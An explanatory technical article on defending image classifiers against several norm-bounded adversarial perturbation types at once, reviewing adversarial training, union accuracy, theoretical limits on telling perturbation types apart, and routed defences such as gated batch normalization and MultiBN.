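# Routing and specialization by perturbation type as a defence against several kinds of adversarial perturbation

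## Perturbation types, union accuracy and the idea of routing

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a photograph, the alteration is usually too faint, or affects too few pixels, to change what a person sees, but the classifier may label a cat as a truck. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images. However, a model trained to withstand one kind of alteration, such as a faint change to every pixel, often fails against another, such as a strong change to a few pixels.

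One response is to specialize by giving each type of perturbation its own parameters, from a few normalization layers to a whole network. A component called a router then selects which parameters process an image, based on the image itself.

### Three norm balls

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1. A perturbation adds some amount to each number. A perturbation type is a set of perturbations the attacker can use, and researchers usually define it by capping a norm, which measures the overall size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All perturbations whose norm is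 at most a chosen radius form a norm ball. The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (about 0.031; some papers use 0.03), 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

These balls permit very different changes. Inside the ℓ∞ ball, an attacker can shift every number by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. That change has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74, and an ℓ1 length of 3072 × 8/255, about 96, so it lies far outside the other two balls. Inside the ℓ1 ball, the attacker can change twelve numbers by the full brightness range and leave the other 3,060 alone, which exceeds the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of about 32. An ℓ1 perturbation spread evenly over all the numbers can change each by only about one brightness step. None of the balls contains another, but they overlap. For example, shifting 250 numbers by 8/255 satisfies all three limits. Such a perturbation has no single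 type, which is a problem for a router that must assign one.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that a linear classifier robust to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations is also robust to ℓ2 perturbations up to a certain size. A linear classifier separates classes with a flat boundary. If that boundary misses both the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ ball around an image, it also misses every point on a straight line between them, and at the usual radii this larger region contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.6178. Neural networks are not linear, but a network that Croce and Hein trained only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations kept 66.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, compared with 68.7% for one trained on ℓ2 perturbations. If each perturbation type is to have an expert, the ℓ2 expert therefore looks the most dispensable.

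### Adversarial training, PGD and AutoAttack

Adversarial training nests one optimization problem inside another. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write it in roughly this form, where f is the classifier with parameters θ, L the loss, and S the allowed set:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in S of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss on image xᵢ, with true label yᵢ, as large as possible, and in the outer part the defender chooses parameters that keep that loss low. The inner maximum cannot feasibly be computed exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss changes with each number in the image, takes a step that raises the loss, returns to the nearest allowed point if the step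 has left the ball, and repeats, typically ten to a hundred times.

The form of the step depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, every number moves up or down by the same amount, following the sign of its gradient. In ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself. In ℓ1, the steepest step changes only one number, which is very slow, so practical versions change many of the most influential numbers at once.

PGD is also used to test the finished model. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't show that it is robust, because the attack may have got stuck. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a clear case of this problem, known as gradient masking, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their ℓ∞-trained network had learned filters that ignore any pixel value below a threshold. The gradient is zero below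 that threshold, so PGD in ℓ1 and ℓ2 had no gradient to follow. This made the network look robust, but attacks that don't use gradients broke it.

AutoAttack reduces this risk by running four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of APGD with different loss functions; APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. Measured accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 model scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD at radius 8/255 and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

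RobustBench, a standard public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack at one fixed radius per norm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that the ranking depends on the choice of radius. When they varied the radius, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2. Small differences between defences at a single radius therefore deserve little weight.

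### Accuracy under each type and under all of them

Suppose an attacker tries all three types on five test images, and the classifier ends up right or wrong as follows.

| Image | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | Every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| D | right | right | wrong | wrong |
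| E | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The first three percentages are per-type accuracies. The last is union accuracy, the share of images that survive every attack of every type. It measures accuracy against an attacker who picks the most damaging type for each image, so Tramèr and Boneh prefer it to the average (here 67%) as a measure of security. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest per-type accuracy, as *S2O* (2026) notes, and in the toy table it is much lower. In trained networks, it tends to be close to that limit. Tramèr and Boneh's models were, for most images, robust either to all the types or to none.

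Papers use the term "union" differently. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy, which is more lenient than true union accuracy and not comparable with it. Even true union accuracy leaves out attackers who blend types, for instance by adding a half-size ℓ1 perturbation to a half-size ℓ∞ one. On CIFAR-10, such blends modestly lowered the accuracy of one of Tramèr and Boneh's models, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Blending ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

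The obvious alternative to routing is a shared model, one network with one set of parameters that trains against several types at once. Three methods recur:

- AVG, from Tramèr and Boneh, attacks each training image with every type and averages the losses.
- MAX, also theirs, trains only on whichever of those perturbations gives the highest loss.
- MSD (multi steepest descent), from Maini and colleagues, builds a single perturbation by trying a step of each type at every iteration and keeping the one that raises the loss most.

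All three take longer than training against one type. On the same hardware, Croce and Hein timed an epoch, one pass through the training images, at 151 seconds for ℓ∞ alone, 306 for MSD, 466 for MAX and 479 for AVG. Measured union accuracy also depends on the attacks used to measure it. Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% for their MSD model, but Croce and Hein got 41.4% when they attacked the same network with APGD at almost the same radii.

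### Specialists against all three types

In *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) tested how badly a specialist does outside its own type. They trained three copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, each on an even mix of clean images and PGD perturbations of one type. They then ran several attacks of every type on each copy, with radii of 12, 0.5 and 0.03. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

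| Specialist (Liu and colleagues) | Clean images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 84.3 | 22.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 87.9 | 34.2 | 51.0 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 84.2 | 17.9 | 50.3 | 42.1 | 17.8 |

In the ℓ1 row, the ℓ1 specialist is unexpectedly less accurate than the ℓ2 specialist, even though it was trained on ℓ1 attacks. Its accuracy was 70.3% under the PGD attack used in training but only 22.4% under a stronger ℓ1 attack. Maini and colleagues had already found the same failure in a larger network, where the ℓ1 specialist was 7.9% accurate under ℓ1 attacks.

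Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, traced much of the trouble to the ℓ1 attack used in training. Earlier versions of ℓ1 PGD projected onto the ℓ1 ball, then clipped colour values to the valid range of 0 to 1. The clipping wasted part of the budget, so the attack could not reach some allowed perturbations. A network can learn to resist such a limited attack without becoming robust. Croce and Hein replaced the two operations with one exact projection and made the number of values changed at each step adaptive. They used the improved attack for training and in an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack.

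The results change with the repaired attack. The next table, from Croce and Hein's fine-tuning paper, gives results for a larger network, PreAct ResNet-18, averaged over three training runs. The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, and the attacks are AutoAttack's two APGD variants, which Croce and Hein consider sufficient for adversarially trained models.

| Specialist (Croce and Hein) | Clean images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
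|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 85.9 | 59.5 | 64.9 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| ℓ2 | 88.9 | 25.3 | 68.7 | 27.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ∞ | 84.0 | 6.3 | 59.7 | 48.1 | 6.3 |

Each specialist is now the most accurate on its own perturbation type. Cross-norm robustness, a specialist's accuracy under types absent from its training, varies widely. Every specialist is fairly robust to ℓ2 perturbations, but training on ℓ1 gives little robustness to ℓ∞ and vice versa, and the ℓ∞ specialist has almost no robustness to ℓ1.

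Larger networks have the same problem. A far larger ℓ∞-trained network in the same paper, trained with extra data, reached 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ but 8.1% under ℓ1. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 fell from 29.8% under ℓ∞ to zero under ℓ1. *Auto-ART* (2026) compared ten RobustBench models and reported an average accuracy drop of 23.5 percentage points between ℓ∞ and each model's worst norm, which was usually ℓ1 for ℓ∞-trained models.

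### What routing needs in order to work

The best accuracies in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns of the second table are 59.5%, 68.7% and 48.1%. A router that always sent a perturbed image to the matching specialist would achieve all three, and its union accuracy could reach at most 48.1%, more than twice that of any single specialist. But misrouting can do serious harm. In the same table, ℓ1 perturbations that reach the ℓ∞ specialist can reduce accuracy to 6.3%. Whether a defender can improve union accuracy through routing while avoiding such losses depends on three premises.

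1. Perturbation types can be told apart from the image alone.
2. Specialists beat a shared model on their own type.
3. An attacker cannot cheaply cause misrouting.

Perturbation types are sometimes easy to tell apart. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a rotated CIFAR-10 image has black corners, so a simple rule could send images with black corners to a rotation specialist and the rest to an ℓ∞ specialist. Perturbations from different norm balls have no such obvious marker, and Tramèr and Boneh describe a two-class problem where telling them apart is impossible. In this problem, one strong feature usually matches the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature of an input from class A, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all the weak features of an input from class B. Both attacks produce an input with a strong feature typical of B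 and weak features typical of A, so no router can tell which attack was used. Averaged over the two types, every classifier is then wrong at least half the time, even one that combines a router with two excellent specialists. Real images need not behave like this, but the example shows that routing cannot resolve a conflict between types unless the perturbed inputs can be told apart.

Some early evidence suggests that specialists outperform a shared model. Tramèr and Boneh's shared models usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than a specialist's on its own perturbation type. A router that picks the right specialist can gain at most this margin, and better training of shared models would shrink it.

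Misrouting is the hardest of the three to assess from tables like those above, because each entry comes from an attack on one specialist alone. Against a routed system, a single perturbation has to both steer the router to a weak expert and fool that expert, within one budget. If the steering uses up most of the budget, the system keeps much of its specialists' robustness. If it uses very little, accuracy falls towards the weakest entry in each column. Tramèr and Boneh warned of this outcome for ensembles, in which two classifiers that are each robust to one type can together be robust to neither.

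## Whether perturbation types can be told apart

A router has to infer from a single image which type of perturbation, if any, the image carries. Liu and colleagues assume that this is possible and call their assumption the multi-domain hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the set of clean images, D⁰, and the sets of adversarial examples produced by N perturbation types, D¹ to Dᴺ, come from different domains, meaning that each set follows its own probability distribution. Their experiments use three perturbation types, so the router has four domains to separate: clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

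Two earlier findings suggested that perturbation types can be told apart. Networks trained against one type do poorly against others, and detectors can separate adversarial images from clean ones. Neither is strong evidence, because poor transfer is a property of the trained networks, and a detector may recognize adversarial images without identifying which attack made them. Liu and colleagues therefore added a proof for linear classifiers and measurements on trained networks.

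### Distances between types for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from an image x and predicts class +1 or −1 according to the sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so an attacker facing an image of class y wants the δ that makes −y(w·δ) as large as possible. For a radius of ε, the best choices are these, where i is the position of the largest weight:

| Norm | Best perturbation | Effect on the image |
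|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | −yε·sign(wᵢ) at position i, zero elsewhere | one value changes by ε |
| ℓ2 | −yε·w/‖w‖₂ | each value changes in proportion to its weight |
| ℓ∞ | −yε·sign(wⱼ) at every position j | every value changes by ε |

None of these depends on x. Each attack moves all images of class y by the same vector, so the attacked images follow the clean distribution, shifted as a block. Liu and colleagues measure the gap between two such distributions with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For two shifted copies of the same distribution, it equals the length of the difference between the shifts. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ shifts agree at position i and differ by ε at the other d − 1 positions, where d is the number of values in the image. The same subtraction handles the other pairs:

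W(ℓ1, ℓ∞) = ε√(d − 1)

W(ℓ1, ℓ2) = ε√(2 − 2|wᵢ|/‖w‖₂)

W(ℓ2, ℓ∞) = ε√(d + 1 − 2‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)

All three are positive except in degenerate cases, such as a classifier that uses only one value, for which the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are the same.

The formulas use one ε for every norm, whereas the ℓ1 radius in the experiments is 400 times the ℓ∞ radius. With 12 for ℓ1, 0.03 for ℓ∞ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the distance becomes

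√((12 − 0.03)² + 3071 × 0.03²) ≈ 12.1

Almost all of that distance comes from the one value that changes by 12. But colour values have to stay between 0 and 1, so no attacker can make that change. The best ℓ1 attack within this limit changes the most heavily weighted values as far as it can, one after another, until the budget runs out. If twelve values can each change by 1, the two attacked versions of the image are only about 3.7 apart. If each value can change by only 0.5, the attack changes 24 of them and the distance is about 2.8. How far each value can change also differs from image to image, so the ℓ1 attack no longer moves every image by the same vector, and the argument from shifted copies holds only approximately.

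For an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, the distance between the two perturbations is between 1.16 and 1.73, depending on how similar the classifier's weights are in magnitude. It is smallest when all weights have the same magnitude, because the perturbations then have the same direction and differ only in size.

The distance between the perturbation types therefore stays positive at realistic radii, but this only shows that their distributions are not identical. A router has to identify the type from one image, which requires much more separation. Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the shifts of two equally common attacks differ by a length Δ. The best possible router is then right with probability Φ(Δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54% for Δ = 0.2σ and 98% for Δ = 4σ, although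 the Wasserstein distance is positive in both cases.

Another gap in the argument is that each formula compares two attacks on images of the same class, but the router does not receive the class label. For images of the other class, every shift is in the opposite direction.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

This gap is fatal in the two-class problem of Tramèr and Boneh, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The weak features x₁ to x_d are independent and normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

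Take α = 2, d = 3,071 and p₀ = 0.95. A single weak feature is nearly useless, since its mean is only 0.036 in one direction or the other, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. This makes it easy to build two good specialists:

- An ℓ∞ specialist looks only at the sign of x₀. It is 95% accurate under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1.
- An ℓ1 specialist adds up the weak features. An ℓ1 perturbation of size 2 can move the sum by at most 2, while its mean is about 111 in absolute value, so accuracy stays at 97.5%.

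Tramèr and Boneh's theorem concerns an ℓ1 radius of 2 and an ℓ∞ radius of 2η, which are exactly the sizes the attacks require. Changing x₀ from +1 to −1 takes an ℓ1 perturbation of size 2, and moving the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη takes an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2η. Each attack thus replaces one group of features with those of the opposite class and leaves the other group unchanged.

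Only two patterns can result. In the first, the strong feature is typical of class +1 and the weak features are typical of class −1. In the second, the classes are swapped. Let a be the probability that a given classifier predicts +1 on the first pattern, and let b be the probability that it predicts +1 on the second.

| True class | Attack | Strong feature typical of | Weak features typical of | Chance of a right answer |
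|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞ | +1 | −1 | a |
| −1 | ℓ1 | +1 | −1 | 1 − a |
| −1 | ℓ∞ | −1 | +1 | 1 − b |
| +1 | ℓ1 | −1 | +1 | b |

Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is (a + 1 − b)/2, and accuracy under the ℓ1 attack is (b + 1 − a)/2. The two always add up to 1, so a classifier that is 95% accurate against one attack is 5% accurate against the other, and the average error is at least one half. This holds for any classifier, including one that uses routing.

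The table also shows that, within class +1, the strong feature alone identifies the attack 95% of the time. But when the classes are pooled, both attacks produce the two patterns in equal proportions, so their distributions are identical and no router can identify the attack more than 50% of the time. In this data model, the multi-domain hypothesis therefore holds within each class but not for the data as a whole.

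Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if every model's average error over the two is at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes. For two classes, this threshold is one half, the error rate of a constant guess, and their theorem reaches it. The threshold makes little sense for more classes. With ten classes, a constant guess is wrong 90% of the time, but the definition requires an error of only 10%, which almost any pair of types on CIFAR-10 would satisfy. Their verbal description, that no model does better than a trivial one, would correspond to a threshold of 1 − 1/|C|.

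They prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, x₀ varies a little around ±1, and the spatial attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, hiding it among the weak features. With N = 49 (shifts of up to three pixels in each direction), α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, two separate classifiers, one for ℓ∞ perturbations and one for spatial ones, each have an error rate below 10% on their own type. No single classifier gets its average error over the two types below about 42.5%. The data model leaves out the black corners that show a photograph has been rotated, so this result may not carry over to real images.

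### Radii, attacks and the room between classes

In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved, also for a toy task, that adversarial examples of different perturbation types have different distributions and can therefore be distinguished. Their experiments on several ℓp attacks and on common corruptions, such as blur or noise, supported this. The theorem cannot extend to every data distribution, radius and attack, because Tramèr and Boneh's model would contradict it. Small changes to that model show that whether the types can be distinguished depends heavily on these conditions.

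The radii matter most. If the ℓ1 radius falls from 2 to 1.5 and the other numbers from above stay the same, including the ℓ∞ radius 2η of 0.072, an ℓ1 attacker can push x₀ from 1 only as far as −0.5, while an ℓ∞ attack leaves x₀ within 0.072 of +1 or −1. A simple router can use this difference by classifying according to the sign of x₀ when its absolute value is larger than 0.7, and adding up the weak features otherwise. Routing was hopeless at an ℓ1 radius of 2, but at 1.5 this system is at least 95% accurate against ℓ∞ attacks and at least 92% accurate against ℓ1 attacks. Below an ℓ1 radius of 1, routing is unnecessary because the sign of x₀ alone withstands both types. Tramèr and Boneh likewise point out that other settings of their model allow joint robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞, though only for a non-linear classifier.

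A router's accuracy also depends on the choice of attack. At the earlier ℓ1 radius of 2, the theorem rules out any successful router. Suppose both attackers use the standard attacks on a linear classifier whose weights are positive and largest on x₀. The ℓ1 attack changes x₀ by exactly 2, so its absolute value becomes 1 or 3. The ℓ∞ attack shifts every feature by 0.072, so the absolute value of x₀ becomes 0.93 or 1.07. A router can therefore identify the attack every time from this value. But the ℓ∞ attacker can leave x₀ alone, which barely weakens the attack, and the router can then only guess. A router can thus be perfectly accurate on two standard attacks and still fail completely against an attacker who may use any perturbation in the same two balls.

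The remaining condition is how close the classes are to each other, and photographs seem to do better on it than the toy model. Suppose an ℓ1 attack on a picture of a cat and an ℓ∞ attack on a picture of a truck produced the same image. The two originals could then differ by at most 12 + 3072 × 0.03, or about 104, in the ℓ1 norm, which is less than nine brightness steps per colour value on average. Pictures of different objects almost never match that closely, so the perturbed image nearly always contains enough information to recover the label. It is still unknown whether networks use that information. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that current models learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the toy model's features. If so, the conflict could appear inside a network even though the images don't make it unavoidable.

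### Norm balls and the attacks that sample them

The overlap between the norm balls includes strong perturbations as well as weak ones. Changing 576 values by 0.5/24 each, about 0.021, gives an ℓ1 norm of exactly 12 and an ℓ2 norm of exactly 0.5. This perturbation reaches both the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits and still lies inside the ℓ∞ ball.

Overlap between the balls does little harm by itself. A specialist that is robust to its own ball withstands every perturbation in it, whatever type the router assigned. The router can therefore get the type wrong quite often without doing harm, provided that it sends each perturbation to a specialist whose ball contains it.

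Ordinary training does not teach a router to identify every perturbation's type, because the label on each training example records which attack made it, and each attack samples its ball in a characteristic way. PGD tends to produce a faint change across the whole image in ℓ∞ and strong changes in a few places in ℓ1. A router can tell these two patterns apart without having learned anything about the rest of either ball. The ℓ1 ball also contains perturbations that change six values by the full range and the other 3,066 by about 0.002 each. These perturbations lie far outside the ℓ∞ ball but change every value, and nothing in the training data determines where the router would send them.

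### Batch statistics and the accuracy of the gates

Liu and colleagues' measurements on trained networks all concern attacks of this standard kind. They began with batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a layer using that channel's mean and variance over a batch of images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with four sets of these statistics, one each for clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images, and specified which set to use for each batch. The four image types shared all other parameters. The means and variances clearly differed between image types in 16 randomly chosen channels of an early layer of VGG-16, a standard image network.

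This supports the hypothesis more for batches than for single images. An average over thousands of images can differ reliably between two attacks even when the values for individual images overlap almost completely. Similarly, the Wasserstein distance can be positive even when routing is barely better than chance.

In the first layer, the statistics of the four domains were almost indistinguishable, both in VGG-16 and in a larger network. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who did not explain it. One likely reason is that the first layer is a linear filter, so a perturbation shifts a channel's mean almost entirely through the perturbation's average in each colour. If the attack raises about as many values as it lowers, that average is close to zero. Local patterns may still reveal the attack, but a channel-wide mean does not capture them.

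Liu and colleagues also compared the three specialists and an undefended network by adding noise of one spatial frequency at a time to 1,000 test images. The ℓ2 specialist was more vulnerable to high frequencies, and the ℓ∞ specialist was comparatively robust to middle ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that the perturbation types have different frequencies. The test supports this only indirectly, because all four networks received the same noise and differed in which frequencies they were vulnerable to.

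The accuracy of the gates in Liu and colleagues' defence is more direct evidence. Each normalization layer has a gate, a small network that assigns its input to one of the four domains. The figures below give the gates' accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks, the same kind used to train the gates. Guessing would give 25%.

| Gate | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
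| 1st | 79.7 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 84.8 | 84.6 |
| 2nd | 77.2 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| 7th | 71.7 | 81.2 | 67.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| 13th | 63.9 | 71.2 | 64.1 | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| 19th | 62.7 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 65.9 |

The perturbations clearly leave traces that a small network can find. The gate is most accurate at the first layer, even though the batch statistics hardly differ there. Liu and colleagues suggest that its convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, pick up differences that the statistics miss. The later gates' simpler design, without convolutions, explains little of the decline in accuracy, since accuracy falls by less than two points between the first gate and the second.

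Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to features of different domains becoming entangled in deeper layers. This need not be a defect, because their defence normalizes each domain separately so that later layers receive similar features from all of them. The better this works, the less information a later gate has for telling the domains apart. Gate accuracy falls most on ℓ2 images, which the first gate recognizes best. It drops by about 25 points, mostly by the seventh gate.

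Errors are still common. The first gate misclassifies one clean image in five as attacked, and accuracy falls further when an attack targets the gates. On MNIST, the two gates of a small network recognized clean images and ℓ∞ attacks more than 94% of the time, but ℓ1 attacks only 78.2% and 74.5%. The hardest type to recognize therefore depends on the dataset.

### Recognizing the attack algorithm

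Other researchers have tried to identify which algorithm produced an adversarial example. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) attacked four undefended networks with five algorithms. These were PGD, DeepFool (which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary), an attack that alters only a small patch of the image, and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), which maximizes the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. They then trained another network to sort CIFAR-10 images into six classes, one for clean images and one for each attack.

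That network was right 57.5% of the time when given only the image, and 94.2% when also given the exact perturbation. A defender never has the exact perturbation, so another network was trained to reconstruct the clean image. Subtracting its output from the input gave an estimate of the perturbation.

| True class (CIFAR-10, accuracy in per cent) | Image alone | With exact perturbation | With estimated perturbation |
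|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD | 73.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 99.9 | 97.4 |
| CW, ℓ2 | 73.4 | 98.6 | 96.6 |
| CW, ℓ∞ | 33.4 | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| All images | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 |

The estimate worked as well as the exact perturbation. Since Souri and colleagues computed it from the image alone, the information needed to tell the types apart must have been in the image, and the first network had failed to extract it. A low score for a particular router is therefore weak evidence that the types are inseparable. The gates that Liu and colleagues built might do considerably better with a similar reconstruction step. However, the advantage shrinks on harder data such as Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images. There, the estimated perturbation gave 85.5%, compared with 95.7% for the exact one and 59.4% for the image alone.

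These results also show that a norm ball does not determine an attack's signature. Souri and colleagues ran PGD, the patch attack and the ℓ∞ version of CW within the same three ℓ∞ balls, yet their network recognized PGD and patch examples almost perfectly. It had learned patterns specific to each algorithm. A router trained on one attack per norm can do the same undetected, because the algorithm and the norm always coincide in its training data. Testing the router on several algorithms per norm, including some absent from training, would show whether it had learned to recognize the algorithm or the norm.

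*PRAT* (2023) covers a wider range of attacks and finds that some are much easier to identify than others. Universal attacks, which use one perturbation for many images, leave recognizable patterns. So do decision-based attacks, which use only the model's final answers, except for the boundary attack, which moves randomly along the decision boundary while shrinking the perturbation. Most of the confusion is among DeepFool, CW and NewtonFool, gradient-based attacks that tailor a nearly invisible perturbation to each image. The attacks that are hardest to identify are thus mostly those that produce the smallest perturbations. Such perturbations are also the most likely to lie in several norm balls at once, where a router's mistake does the least harm.

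## Separate batch normalization for each perturbation type

Batch normalization layers hold only a few numbers per channel, so a network can keep a separate copy of them for each perturbation type and share its convolutions, which contain most of the parameters. Liu and colleagues take this approach in their defence, gated batch normalization (GBN), which uses gates to choose among the copies.

### What a batch normalization layer stores

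Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the layer to speed up training. A convolutional layer turns an image into a set of channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. Batch normalization takes one channel at a time, computes its mean μ and variance σ² over every position in every image of the current batch, and replaces each value x with

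y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ξ) + β

where ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction has mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. The scale γ and the shift β are ordinary parameters that the network learns by gradient descent, and with the right values they can undo the normalization altogether. The mean and variance are measurements of the data.

At test time, the answer for one image shouldn't depend on which other images are in the batch. The layer therefore keeps running averages during training and uses them afterwards. After each batch, the stored mean moves a small fraction α of the way towards the batch's mean:

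stored mean ← (1 − α) × stored mean + α × batch mean

The stored variance follows the same rule. With α = 0.1, a common setting, the last fifty batches carry almost all the weight. The stored values therefore describe the earlier layers' outputs for images seen late in training.

A single mean and variance describe a mix of clean and attacked images poorly. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 2 and variance 3 on attacked ones. An equal mixture has mean 1 and variance 3. After normalization with these values, the clean images have mean −0.58 and variance 0.33, and the attacked ones have mean 0.58 and variance 1. Later layers then have to handle inputs with two different distributions.

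Once training ends, all four numbers are fixed, and Ioffe and Szegedy point out that the layer reduces to a straight line:

y = ax + b, where a = γ/√(σ² + ξ) and b = β − aμ

At test time, each copy of the layer therefore applies one slope and one intercept per channel. Two copies can differ in their stored statistics, their scale and shift, or both, but the finished network uses only the resulting slopes and intercepts.

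### From branches chosen by hand to a learned choice

Researchers first used separate copies of batch normalization layers for clean and attacked images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 16/255, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. When the training batches contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the network was 20.9% accurate under PGD with 2,000 steps. Without the clean images, accuracy rose to 39.2%.

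Xie and Yuille blamed the mixed statistics. They proposed that clean and attacked images come from two different domains, an idea Liu and colleagues later extended to several perturbation types. They gave each domain its own batch normalization, or branch, and shared everything else. The adversarial branch reached 38.3% accuracy under attack even though clean images had stayed in the training data. On clean images, the clean branch was 79.3% accurate, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training and only 64.4% for the adversarial branch. Neither branch gave both high figures, and the network had no way to select between them, so Xie and Yuille set the branch by hand and reported each one separately.

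*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which adds attacked images to the training data to improve accuracy on ordinary images. The attacked images pass through an auxiliary batch normalization branch during training. The finished model drops this branch and sends every test image through the clean one, so there is no need to choose a branch at test time. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, from 84.5% to 85.2%, but it gives no protection against an attacker. Xie and colleagues also suggested keeping one auxiliary branch for each further source of training images, and defences against several perturbation types adopted a similar layout.

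A defence must choose a branch without being told the perturbation type. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, added a router for this to MultiBN, their method for classifying actions in video clips. Each normalization layer has three branches, for clean videos, norm-bounded attacks and "physically realizable" attacks, which imitate stickers or frames placed in a scene. The router is a separate small network that runs once on the raw video and outputs three weights. Every normalization layer uses these same weights to sum its branches' outputs.

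Lo and Patel trained on one attack from each group: PGD at 4/255, and a 30-by-30-pixel rectangle of arbitrary content on 112-by-112-pixel frames. They used two more attacks only in testing, one that fills the border of each frame and one that changes 100 scattered pixels per frame. The next table shows percentage accuracy on the action dataset UCF-101 when they forced all videos through one branch and attacked that branch.

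| Branch (Lo and Patel) | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7 | 21.3 | 13.5 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
| Norm-bounded | 79.0 | 46.4 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 60.4 |
| Physical | 83.0 | 23.5 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 26.6 |

The branches specialize strongly, although they share every convolution. Each branch also generalizes to the unseen attack from its own group. Choosing the wrong branch greatly reduces accuracy. Under a rectangle attack, accuracy is 65.6% with the physical branch and 7.7% with the norm-bounded one.

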